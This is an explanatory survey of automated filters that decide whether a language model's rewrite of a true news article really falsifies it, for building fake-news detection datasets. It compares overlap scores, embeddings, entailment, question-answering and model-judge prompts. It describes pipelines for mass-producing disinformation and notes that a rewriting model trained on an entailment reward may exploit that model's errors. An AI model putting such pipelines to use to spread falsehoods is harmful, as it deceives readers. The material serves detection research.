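# Automated qualification filters for generated disinformation: telling changed articles from copies

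## Why generated disinformation is checked against its source

A qualification filter automatically accepts or rejects a news article that a language model has generated. Researchers who study disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive, use these filters when they build collections of false news. (Misinformation is the wider term. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as false or misleading information regardless of intent.) For many of these collections, researchers have a language model rewrite a true report, the source article, into a false version, the generated article, which they store under the label "fake". The model does not always follow the instruction, and may instead refuse, change the subject, or return the source article almost word for word. Nobody reads all of the thousands of outputs, so the filter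 decides which ones to keep.

### What the false articles are for

Most disinformation that researchers generate is used to train detectors, programs that sort articles into true and false. Training requires labelled examples of both, and human-written ones are slow to gather. Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, point out that disreputable outlets also print accurate stories, so annotators have to check every claim in every article. False articles often disappear soon after posting, and fact-checking sites provide only small sets of examples.

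Generating labelled text is much cheaper than paying people to label it. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reproduces a comparison from sentiment classification in which GPT-3, an early model, produced 3,000 labelled sentences for $14.37 in about 46 minutes. Human labelling of the same number cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 generated sentences reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences. The survey lists filtering out bad examples as one of the remedies.

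Other researchers generate false articles to see what models will produce. For *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked ten models for news articles supporting 20 known disinformation narratives and collected 1,200 texts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the more recent *VEX-Bench*, which contains 5,880 articles, on seven frontier models. Half of its tasks are to fabricate an article on a given topic without a source, and the other half are to rewrite a factual article so that it misleads.

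One reason to generate disinformation from a true article is that the result is more realistic. Huang and McKeown read about 40 human-written articles that spread false claims and found that more than 55% mixed correct and inaccurate information, often with only one or two false claims per article. Rewriting a true article naturally produces that mixture and keeps the original's real names, institutions and attributions.

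Articles that mix truth and falsehood are also harder to detect. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) built MANYFAKE, a benchmark of 6,798 generated articles. The best detector they tried caught about 95% of the articles that expanded on a false statement, but only 61% to 66% of those that slightly misrepresented a true one.

The source article also lets the researcher do much of the checking by comparing two texts, rather than by investigating the events the generated article reports. This works only if the source is true, which is why Huang and McKeown drew theirs from trustworthy media.

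### From source article to dataset

The researcher selects a source article, the model rewrites it, and the filter examines the generated article, usually alongside its source. The article is then added to the dataset, discarded, or regenerated.

For *BharatGather*, a dataset about mass gatherings in India, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used a program to compute an overlap score, which measures how much wording each generated text shares with its source. If the score fell outside a permitted range, the model could try up to three more times. In *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model a yes-or-no question about each article and discarded the articles that failed.

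The label on a generated article usually comes from the instruction that produced it. Bramhecha and colleagues marked a record false if they had requested a false version and true if they had requested a true one, without reading the text to decide. If they requested a false version and got a paraphrase, it would therefore enter the dataset as false as long as its overlap score fell within the permitted range.

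Datasets often need machine-written true articles too, since a detector trained only on human-written truth and machine-written falsehood can learn to recognise authorship instead of falsehood. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) produced both kinds of machine-written article from true news, altering the facts for the false articles and paraphrasing for the true ones. The filter therefore has to accept faithful paraphrases in the true half of the dataset and reject them in the false half. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) used only light paraphrasing for its machine-written real news, because heavier rewriting could change whether the story was true.

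### How a rewrite fails

In an invented source article, the council of Harrow Bay votes 6 to 1 to keep the public library open on Sundays. A successful falsification might report that the council voted to close it on Sundays. The model can fail to produce one in several ways.

A language model asked to write disinformation can refuse. Human annotators counted 35 outright refusals among the 120 texts that Vykopal and colleagues obtained from one model, Falcon. A refusal is easy to spot because it does not resemble a news report and tends to use stock phrases.

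A language model asked to write disinformation can add a disclaimer to the article saying that the story is fictional. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?* (2024), the model often explained its own falsehoods without being asked. If such an explanation stays in the text, a detector can use it to identify the article as false.

A model asked to write disinformation can instead correct the intended falsehood, reporting, say, that the library will stay open on Sundays despite rumours of closure. Such a correction reads like news and stays on the subject, so a search for stock phrases may miss it. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) used a language model to judge whether each generated text agreed with the false narrative it was meant to support. It found 266 texts that disagreed,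 but only 20 after excluding those in which the generating model's safety behaviour had been active, so open disagreement came mostly from safety training rather than confusion. Wang and colleagues found refusals, fiction notices and corrections in a sample of MANYFAKE, and removed all three with a keyword filter followed by a language model.

A generated article can drift from its source to another subject, such as the price of swimming lessons in Harrow Bay. The drifted article may well be false, but comparing it with the source cannot show whether it is. Wang and colleagues assigned topics again after the articles were finished to capture this drift.

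Generated text can also leave the facts unchanged. A verbatim repeat reproduces the source exactly or almost exactly. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the claims, as in "Sunday opening will continue at the town library after six of seven councillors backed it." Vykopal and colleagues noticed that models sometimes fell back on paraphrase. Huang and McKeown, who replaced single sentences, show a generated sentence that had less detail than the original but otherwise the same message. A trivial alteration is similar to these because it changes a fact too slightly to affect what a reader would conclude, such as by moving the vote from Tuesday to Wednesday.

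A copy of the source article is hard to filter out because it has none of the defects of other failed outputs. It is fluent, stays on the subject, quotes real people and was written by a professional journalist, so it tends to do well on checks that look only at the generated article. Wang and colleagues, for example, automatically screened their articles for word count, sentence length, readability and repetition, and an ordinary news report would pass on all four. Fact-checking would not expose a fault either, since the report is true. Yet the copy is labelled "fake", and if the same dataset contains the source article labelled "real", the detector receives two nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

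Fact-checking a rewrite without its source has a milder form of the same problem. When Huang and colleagues had an automated agent check the rewrites in VEX-Bench against the web, it found support for 25% to 83% of the claims, depending on the generation method. A rewrite can still be disinformation when most of its claims are supported, because one false claim among nine true ones can reverse the meaning of a story. But a high share of supported claims gives the checker little evidence of manipulation. Huang and colleagues conclude that only direct comparison with the source would reveal the manipulation in the rewrites that stayed closest to the facts.

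### The filter's two errors

A filter can keep an article that it should have rejected, which is a false acceptance, or discard one that it should have kept, which is a false rejection. Suppose a model generates 100 articles. Careful human readers find that 70 of them falsify their sources and that 30 are copies, paraphrases or other failures. The filter then gives its own verdicts:

| Human readers' finding | Filter keeps | Filter discards | Total |
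|---|---|---|---|
| Article falsifies its source | 63 (correct) | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
| Article does not | 12 (false acceptances) | 18 (correct) | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Precision is the share of kept articles that are real falsifications, here 63 of 75, or 84%. Recall is the share of real falsifications that the filter keeps, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The acceptance rate is the share of all generated articles that the filter keeps, here 75%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of failures that the filter keeps, here 12 of 30, or 40%. The false-rejection rate is the share of real falsifications that the filter rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%.

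The acceptance rate is the easiest of these figures to obtain, because no one has to read the articles, but it is also the least informative. A much worse filter that kept 45 of the good articles and all 30 failures would also accept 75%, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 64%.

Precision, for its part, depends on the generating model as well as on the filter:

precision = recall × share of real falsifications ÷ acceptance rate

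With the numbers above, that is 0.90 × 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.84. A model that copies more often might produce only 30 real falsifications in 100 articles. With the same two error rates, the filter would keep 27 of those and 28 of the 70 failures, so its precision would fall to 49%. A precision figure measured on one model's output therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another's.

Retrying until an article passes can give the filter more chances to accept a failure. Suppose the model fails to falsify a source article at every attempt, and the filter passes 40% of failures. With one attempt and three retries, the chance that at least one failure passes is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, if the verdicts are independent. Often they are not. For example, a fixed overlap score gives the same verdict on the same copy every time. But retries do raise the chance of accepting a failure when the wording varies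 between attempts or the verdict is partly random.

### Judges, entailment and embeddings

Apart from overlap scores, filters rely mainly on three tools. One is the model judge, a language model prompted to assess a text or compare two. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the usual forms of its answer, including a score, a choice between two candidates, a ranking and a written critique. A judge's answers can be consistent without being sound. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

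A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The Harrow Bay article entails "the library will stay open on Sundays" and contradicts "the library will close on Sundays". Huang and McKeown used such a model to discard generated sentences that followed from the sentences they replaced.

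An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text so that texts with related content get vectors close together. The closeness of two vectors, their embedding similarity, depends more on whether the texts share a subject than on whether they agree. Wang and colleagues used this property to search for background material that was related to a true claim but wrong for it.

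### Different, false and deceptive

A generated article can differ from its source, be false, or be capable of deceiving readers, and none of these properties guarantees another. The paraphrase about Sunday opening differs in wording but is true. A report that the council voted to move the library to the moon is different and false, but would not deceive readers. The headline "Councillor votes against Sunday opening" is strictly true and could still mislead them.

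Text generated to mislead can pass an automated filter without being verifiably false, as Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Belief*. They asked language models for misleading narratives about recent events, and a model judge accepted 8,201 of 10,794 (76%) as seemingly credible and worth sharing. Two annotators examined 150 of the accepted texts and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Their agreement across the four categories was poor, but they disagreed only over whether a text was true or unverifiable, so the disputed cases do not affect the finding that no text was verifiably false.

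The judge was also a weak predictor of deceptiveness. Human raters trusted the accepted texts only 0.287 points more than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. With topic and event held constant, the judge accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of texts that gave the reader instructions, so its decisions depended partly on format. The audit gives no error rate for filters that compare a text with its source, because these narratives were not based on source articles. It does show that a large set of accepted "misinformation" can contain very little that is provably false.

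Comparing a generated article with its source shows whether the two differ, but a difference makes the article false only when the source is true and the article contradicts it. A detail that the source never mentions, such as the name of the councillor who voted no, may be invented or correct, and comparing it with the source cannot settle which. Huang and McKeown therefore sent their generated sentences to crowdsourcing workers, who looked for evidence in trustworthy news media, and kept only the sentences that the workers labelled inaccurate. They tested the plausibility of the finished articles in a separate survey, in which three workers rated each of 100 articles.

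## What counts as different: copies, paraphrases, small edits and changed claims

A filter that compares a generated article with its source needs some measure of how the two differ, and the common measures respond to quite different things. Take a 200-word version of the invented Harrow Bay report, which begins, "Harrow Bay council voted 6 to 1 to keep the public library open on Sundays." Further down, it mentions that the library has 42 study desks. The rest is background that would fit either outcome of the vote. A language model asked for a false version might return any of six texts:

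- a copy, identical to the source
- a paraphrase, which rewords every sentence and begins, "Sunday opening will continue at Harrow Bay's public library after councillors backed it by six votes to one"
- a trivial alteration, which changes 42 study desks to 43
- a one-word reversal, which changes "open" to "closed" in the first sentence
- a full reversal, which rewrites the whole report around the opposite decision and begins, "Sunday opening will end at Harrow Bay's public library after councillors opposed it by six votes to one"
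- an unrelated text, about a cycling race

A filter for the false half of a dataset should keep the one-word reversal and the full reversal, and reject the other four.

### Overlap scores

Python's *difflib*, a module in the programming language's standard library, computes a widely available overlap score. It finds the longest run of words that two texts have in common, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. The sequence-matching ratio is

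ratio = 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matched words and T is the total number of words in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

The trivial alteration and the one-word reversal each replace one word in 200. In both cases, 199 words match and the two versions total 400 words, so the ratio is 2 × 199 ÷ 400 = 0.995. The ratio does not depend on which word changed.

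The paraphrase is faithful but scores far lower. Its first sentence has 18 words and the source's has 15, and the only matches are "Harrow" and "public library", which gives 2 × 3 ÷ 33 = 0.18. The first sentence of the full reversal also scores 0.18, because it differs from the paraphrase only in using "end" for "continue" and "opposed" for "backed", and none of those four words occurs in the source sentence.

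Overlap alone cannot separate a copy from a falsification in these tied pairs, because any rule that depends only on the score must treat both texts the same way and so gets at least one wrong. A filter that rejects everything above 0.99 rejects the one-word reversal along with the copy. Raising the cutoff to 0.999 to keep the reversal also lets in the trivial alteration. Adding a lower limit, as Bramhecha and colleagues did with their permitted range for BharatGather, does not help at the lower end of the scale, where the paraphrase and the full reversal score alike.

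ROUGE-L has the same weakness. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed it for grading summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a source of m words and a generated article of n words:

recall R = LCS ÷ m

precision P = LCS ÷ n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 the formula reduces to 2 × LCS ÷ (m + n), which is the sequence-matching ratio with a different way of counting matches. Both one-word edits again score 0.995. Lin reports a very large β for a series of summarization evaluations. With that setting only recall matters, so a generated article that reproduced the whole source and then added a fabricated paragraph would get the maximum score of 1.

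Lin's example shows that word order is only a loose guide to meaning. The sentences "the gunman kill police" and "the gunman police killed" both score 0.5 against "police killed the gunman", though only the first reverses who killed whom.

The software settings also affect the number. According to Python's documentation, the ratio can depend on the order of the two texts. For example, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. By default, the module also treats very frequent items as junk in sequences of 200 items or more. A 200-word article just reaches that length when the program compares words, and nearly every article reaches it when the program compares characters. The figures above assume that the junk rule is off.

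### Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity is an obvious alternative to counting words. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors, u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ideally the paraphrase would be close to the source and both reversals far from it. But the similarity mainly reflects topic, which all five library texts share, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that it leaves out negation.

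*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared faithful rewrites with changed claims, using 8,327 short passages. Each passage had a faithful rewrite and a near-copy in which a language model had altered one fact. An off-the-shelf embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity to the original of 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, and placed the near-copy closer in 99.58% of cases. The test was hard because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals only 116, and the longest rewrites fared worst. Even among the least expanded quarter of rewrites, the near-copies were closer on average. After Adeola trained the model specifically to rank faithful rewrites first, it did so in only 29% of cases.

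Other embedding tests show a lower error rate. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embeddings placed some meaning-changing edits at least as close to the original sentence as a paraphrase. This happened for 31% of edits that swapped a word for its opposite, 29% of negations and 21% of edits that exchanged the roles of two participants. Small edits are harder to detect in long texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a 44-word sentence still had a similarity of 0.98 to the original after "not" was inserted.

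Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to how people write. Writers usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, whereas restating it means replacing most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Reversals scored about 0.72 against their originals and full restatements about 0.06. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

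Frias also found that some embeddings can distinguish reversals from paraphrases when the amount of shared wording is held constant. The two best of nine configurations did so with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random pair from one class above a random pair from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Adeola's result on SNLI fits this explanation. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which people wrote the contradicting sentences from scratch, and the same off-the-shelf model gave contradictions a lower average similarity (0.30) than entailed sentences (0.52).

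No single cutoff can make use of that ability, because in Frias's tests the best cutoff shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording. A filter could also measure how much the wording overlaps and adjust the cutoff to match. Frias fitted such a rule on one set of texts and tried it on two others. It scored 0.750 on the first of these but only 0.533, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The tests used short instructions and only ten pairs per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to news articles. The drop between the two sets is still a reason not to trust a combined cutoff that has been checked on only one dataset.

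If a qualification filter discards the most similar articles as copies, it will tend to lose articles in which a one-word change reverses the claim and keep paraphrases that leave the claim unchanged.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a finer-grained measure that compares embeddings of individual words in context instead of one vector per text, but the difficulty remains. After Lucas and colleagues filtered their machine-written news by other means, the false articles had BERTScores from 0.92 to 1.00 against their sources and the true ones from 0.95 to 1.00, so every true article's score also fell within the range for false ones.

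### How paraphrase research penalises copies

Researchers who build paraphrasing systems had to deal with copies early, because a copy preserves meaning perfectly. Style transfer, where a system has to change a text's style but keep its content, has the same problem, because a measure of preserved content alone would rank an unchanged copy highest.

Mao and Lee (2019) showed in *Polly Want a Cracker* that a standard score can rate copies above the output of a paraphrasing model. They submitted unchanged input sentences as paraphrases and graded them with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with reference paraphrases. On a Twitter dataset, the copies scored 65.3, compared with 45.7 for the best published model, and they still scored higher than that model after losing 42% of their words. On image captions, whose references differ more from the inputs, the copies scored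 lower, at 19.0 against 44.0.

An early remedy was to subtract a penalty for resembling the input. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed

iBLEU = α × BLEU(c, r) − (1 − α) × BLEU(c, s)

where c is the candidate paraphrase, r stands for the references and s is the source sentence. A smaller α means a heavier penalty. When Sun and Zhou lowered α from 1 to 0.7 in tuning their system, its outputs' BLEU score against the source fell from 53.5 to 26.3. Annotators had marked 62 of 200 ratings "almost same" for wording, and that number fell to 9. But the ratings of "same meaning" also fell, from 114 to 60, and below an α of 0.6 the sentences became incomprehensible.

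Subtracting a penalty for overlap with the source does not guarantee that a copy ranks last. Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, found that copies of questions from the website Quora scored higher on iBLEU than all of their models. A copy's score depends on α, the weight iBLEU gives to BLEU against the references, with the remaining 1 − α given to the penalty. Their copies scored 30.4 against the references, and a copy's BLEU against its source is 100, so the iBLEU would be 0.9 × 30.4 − 0.1 × 100 = 17.4 at α = 0.9, but only 4.3 at α = 0.8.

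Niu and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero whenever one of its parts is zero:

BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) ÷ (β ÷ B + 1 ÷ (1 − self-BLEU))

In BERT-iBLEU, B is the BERTScore between source and candidate, and self-BLEU is the BLEU score between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight on similarity, β, was set to 4. For an exact copy, 1 − self-BLEU is zero, which makes the whole score zero however high B is. BERT-iBLEU agreed with human preferences between two paraphrases 68.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for iBLEU. *SMCLM* (2025) still used it, with β = 2.

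The penalty also lowers the scores of near-copies. Replacing one word in the 200-word library report leaves a self-BLEU of about 0.987. If B is 0.99, BERT-iBLEU is about 0.06, close to the zero for an exact copy. A paraphrase with a B of 0.9 and a self-BLEU of 0.2 would score 0.88. This works well for a paraphrase metric but has two drawbacks for a disinformation filter. The one-word change that reverses the claim gets the same 0.06 as the trivial one, and the paraphrase, which the filter must reject, gets the highest score.

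Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, found that greater distance from the source goes with higher human ratings of a paraphrase only up to a fairly small distance. They measured distance as the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, scaled from 0 to 1, and compared pairs of paraphrases from Twitter data. When at least one paraphrase in a pair was within 0.35 of the source, the correlation between the difference in distance and the difference in human rating was 0.64. When both were further away, it was 0.02. Their metric, ParaScore, therefore penalises closeness to the source but gives no further credit for distance above 0.35.

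Shen and colleagues also tested metrics on a dataset after adding unchanged input sentences, each assigned a human score of zero. BERT-iBLEU's correlation with the human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.33, even though it gives exact copies a zero, while ParaScore's barely changed (0.52 and 0.53). They acknowledge that adding copies is an artificial test.

A disinformation filter can use a minimum distance from the source to guard against copies. But a larger distance does not show that the facts have changed, and a minimum of 0.35 would exclude every version of a 200-word article that reverses a claim by changing one word.

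### Entailment in both directions

An entailment check compares what two texts claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates P(S → G), the probability that the source article S entails the generated article G, and the filter keeps G only if that probability is low. A copy and a paraphrase both follow from the source, so the filter rejects both, even though their overlap scores differ widely. An article that reverses a claim by changing one word does not follow from the source, so the filter keeps it.

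Huang and McKeown used this test not only to discard sentences but also to train the model that wrote them. If y* is the original sentence and y′ its replacement, the training reward was

r(y′) = −P(y* → y′)

so replacements that followed from the original earned less. With this reward, the share of replacements that the original entailed fell from 7.8% to 3.2%. Because one NLI model both supplied the reward and identified the failures, part of that drop could come from sentences that exploit the model's errors.

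Testing whether the source entails the generated article misses omissions. Adeola describes entailment using sets of facts, where S entails G when every fact in G is also in S, or F(G) ⊆ F(S). Removing facts from G cannot break that condition. Suppose the library report also said that the council would pay for Sunday opening by closing on Mondays. A version without that sentence would mislead readers about the cost of the decision, but the source would still entail it, and the filter would reject it as if it were a faithful paraphrase.

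Running the model the other way, from G to S, exposes the omission, because the shortened report does not entail the missing sentence. Unfortunately, an honest summary fails the reverse test for the same reason. The two directions together do help to sort the possibilities:

| Source entails generated article | Generated article entails source | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same claims, as in a copy or paraphrase |
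| Yes | No | The generated article leaves something out |
| No | Yes | The generated article adds something |
| No | No | They conflict, each has claims that the other lacks, or they are unrelated |

Text that the source does not entail may still be true. NLI models usually have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral, which covers everything the first text neither entails nor contradicts. The report on the cycling race is neutral with respect to the library report, and it may be entirely true. A paraphrase that adds the year the library was built may also be entirely true. A filter that keeps everything the source does not entail would keep both.

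A stricter filter keeps an article only if the source contradicts it, so it rejects the cycling report. But it rejects false claims about things the source never mentions, such as an invented leak in the library roof. It also keeps the trivial change from 42 desks to 43, because entailment doesn't measure how important a contradiction is. The filter treats that change the same as one from "open" to "closed".

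Whole articles are harder to test because NLI typically works on single factual statements, as Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*. A filter can test each sentence of an article separately, but it must then combine the verdicts. If it averages them, one false sentence in a ten-sentence article leaves 90% of the article entailed, and the falsification looks like a paraphrase. If it keeps an article whenever any sentence fails the test, the model's mistakes add up. With a 5% error rate per faithful sentence, and independent errors, a ten-sentence paraphrase has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of passing as a falsification.

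NLI models can also fail on unfamiliar writing. When Frias replaced embedding similarity with an NLI model, the model's AUROC for detecting changed instructions was 0.83 on the first set of texts and 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 pairs, with an uncertainty interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so the result does not show that the model was useless. Even so, a given model may not apply the logic of entailment well.

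### Comparing answers to questions

A program can also compare content by writing questions, answering each one from the source and from the generated article, and looking for differences between the answers. For example, the answer to "Will the library open on Sundays?" is yes in the source, the copy, the paraphrase and the trivial alteration, and no in both reversals. The cycling report doesn't contain an answer.

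Aperstein and colleagues formalize this method. They define a text's answerable question set as all the questions the text can answer. One text entails another if its set contains all of the other's questions, and two texts are equivalent if their sets are the same. Taken literally, this definition would make the one-word reversal equivalent to the source, since both answer the same questions. Aperstein and colleagues leave contradiction out of their benchmark but explain that the framework can cover it by also comparing the answers, which a filter for false articles needs to do.

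The main advantage over a single score is that the result identifies which fact changed. A researcher can then decide that Sunday opening matters and the number of study desks does not, and so separate the one-word reversal from the trivial alteration. A person or another model still has to decide which questions matter.

Its main weakness is that it misses changes the questions don't cover. There is no practical limit to the number of questions a text can answer, so Aperstein and colleagues use a sample. Suppose the library report contains 25 separate facts and the program asks about a random 10 of them. If the generated article changes one fact, the chance of missing it is 15 in 25, or 60%. Asking about the most important facts first helps only if the changed fact is among them.

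The wording of a question can also hide a change. The answer to "Did the council vote on Sunday opening?" is yes for the source and for both reversals. Questions drawn only from the source cannot reveal additions. If a generated article copied the whole source and added an invented paragraph about a leaking roof, the answers from the two texts would all match. Questions written from the generated article would cover the leak, but the source would contain no answer to compare.

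### The six versions under each check

The table assumes that the NLI and question-answering models make no mistakes. The cosine column shows typical behaviour. Ratios marked with an asterisk are for the first sentence only.

| Version | Should the filter keep it? | Sequence-matching ratio | Cosine similarity | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? | Answers compared with the source's |
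|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | No | 1.000 | 1 | Yes | Yes | All the same |
| Paraphrase | No | 0.18* | High, but sometimes below a one-word edit | Yes | Yes | All the same |
| Trivial alteration | No | 0.995 | Close to 1 | No, contradiction | No | Different on the desks, if a question covers them |
| One-word reversal | Yes | 0.995 | Close to 1 | No, contradiction | No | Different on Sunday opening, if a question covers it |
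| Full reversal | Yes | 0.18* | Fairly high, because the subject is the same | No, contradiction | No | Different on most questions about the decision |
| Unrelated text | No | Near 0 | Low | No, neutral | No | No answers |

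## Filters that ask a model a question: what they accept and reject

A model judge can compare a generated article with its source directly, without computing a score. In principle, it can tell a change of fact from a change of wording, but how well it does so depends heavily on the question it is asked.

### The VLPrompt filter

Sun and colleagues published the full wording of the filter they built for VLPrompt, their method of turning true articles into false ones. They compared VLPrompt with other prompting methods on medical news. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its judge was GPT-3.5 and its strongest generator was GPT-4, but its filter is still a useful example because it is simple.

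The judge received each generated article together with its source, in a separate request from the one that generated the article. It had to answer yes or no and explain why, and a "yes" kept the article. The judge ran at temperature 0 and the generating models at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so at 0 the judge gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same pair.

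Sun and colleagues say a "yes" means that the two articles differ in more than expression and wording, but their prompt is less clear. They first ask the judge whether there are "any differences between the two articles, despite the expression, wording or structure", then tell it to answer "yes" if there are any differences and "no" if the articles are exactly the same.

The two instructions conflict when the generated article is a paraphrase. If a report that the Harrow Bay library will stay open on Sundays is only reworded, the answer to the question is no, but the answer under the reply rule is yes because the two texts are not exactly the same. A judge that follows the rule will keep the paraphrase, and the dataset will label a true article "fake".

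A trivial change, such as 42 study desks becoming 43, passes under either instruction, because the articles differ in more than wording and are not exactly the same. The model is not told which article is the source, nor is it asked whether the difference matters or whether either article is false. An article about a cycling race would also pass, as would a refusal.

GPT-3.5 seems to have been stricter than its instructions, since human evaluators found minor differences from the source in 23 of 80 articles it rejected. Given the same prompt, a newer model that follows instructions more closely could therefore accept more articles with trivial changes.

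### Yields and costs

Sun and colleagues drew source articles at random from a pool of 1,360. For each method, they stopped when they had 180 kept articles or had used up the pool. They defined the success rate as the number of kept articles divided by the number of source articles used. Vicuna, an open model, produced 160 kept articles from the whole pool, so its success rate was 160 ÷ 1,360 = 0.118.

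Each attempt takes two requests, one to generate the article and one to filter it. With a success rate of s, n attempts use 2n requests and leave sn kept articles:

requests per kept article = 2n ÷ sn = 2 ÷ s

For VLPrompt, this gives 2 ÷ 0.647 = 3.09. The lowest possible cost is 2, which a method reaches if the filter keeps everything.

VLPrompt changes several key points of an article together so that they support a new conclusion. The summary method rewrites the article around a different opinion, and the question-answer method changes the answer to one question about the article. The table also includes a version of VLPrompt with an extra step. For methods that reached 180 articles, the number of source articles is calculated from the success rate.

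| Method | Source articles used | Articles kept | Success rate | Requests per kept article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLPrompt | about 278 | 180 | 0.647 | 3.09 |
| Summary | about 310 | 180 | 0.580 | 3.45 |
| Longer VLPrompt, GPT-4 | about 342 | 180 | 0.527 | 3.80 |
| Longer VLPrompt, no style instructions | about 377 | 180 | 0.478 | 4.18 |
| Longer VLPrompt | about 381 | 180 | 0.472 | 4.24 |
| Question-answer | 1,360 | 171 | 0.126 | 15.87 |
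| Longer VLPrompt, Vicuna | 1,360 | 160 | 0.118 | 16.95 |
| Question-answer, about a detail | 1,360 | 114 | 0.084 | 23.81 |

Vicuna ran the longer version of VLPrompt, so the fair comparison for its success rate is 0.472, not 0.647. Sun and colleagues attribute Vicuna's low rate to a small model having to follow long, complex instructions.

They attribute the low success rates of the question-answer methods to the size of the change. A new theme makes an article clearly different from its source, whereas a changed detail often conflicts with the rest of the text. In making the article consistent, the model tends to undo the change. For example, it might write that the library will close on Sundays and then reach a paragraph listing the Sunday opening hours. If it resolves the conflict by restoring the original decision, the article becomes a copy again.

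This explanation is plausible, but the success rates cannot confirm it. A judge that overlooks small changes in long articles would also produce low rates for methods that change details. In terms of the filter's error rates,

success rate = q × recall + (1 − q) × false-acceptance rate

where q is the share of generated articles that really falsify their sources. The detail-level method's rate of 0.084 could come from a perfect filter and a generator that succeeded 8.4% of the time. It could equally come from a generator that succeeded 40% of the time and a filter that kept only 21% of its successes and none of its failures. The first filter makes no mistakes, and the second throws away about four out of five usable articles.

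A high success rate is just as ambiguous. If half of VLPrompt's articles were real falsifications, a filter that kept all of them and 29.4% of the failures would also have a success rate of 0.647. About 23% of the kept articles would then be mislabelled, and each correctly labelled one would have taken 4 requests instead of 3.09. Loosening a filter always makes the number of requests per kept article look better, because false acceptances count as successes.

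### Checking the answer to one question

The question-answer method has its own check. Sun and colleagues adapted the method from *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which studied how false passages affect systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. In one setting, a model changed a true passage as little as possible to make it support a false answer chosen in advance. Adding one such passage per question to the collection cut the systems' scores by 14% to 32%.

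That result shows that many of the passages misled the systems, but not how many passages supported the planned answer. Pan and colleagues describe no step for discarding those that did not, so Sun and colleagues appear to have added the check. They also had the model invent the question and the false answer, so that the method would need no material prepared by people.

The model first answers its question from the source article. It then changes the answer, rewrites the article to match, and answers the same question again from the new version. If the two answers differ, the article goes to the general filter; otherwise it is dropped. The success rates of 0.126 and 0.084 therefore cover only articles that passed both checks. Sun and colleagues report that the general filter discarded a significant portion of the articles that reached it.

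The next table applies both designs to the versions of the library report from the previous section, assuming that the judge makes no reading mistakes and that the full reversal leaves the number of desks at 42.

| Version | Should the filter keep it? | General filter, following its question | General filter, following its reply rule | Answer check: "Will the library open on Sundays?" | Answer check: "How many study desks are there?" |
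|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | No | Keeps no | Keeps no | Keeps no | Keeps no |
| Paraphrase | No | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects | Rejects |
| Trivial alteration | No | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps |
| One-word reversal | Yes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Full reversal | Yes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Unrelated text | No | Keeps | Keeps | Unclear, no answer | Unclear, no answer |

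(In the row for the copy, "keeps no" means the same as "rejects".)

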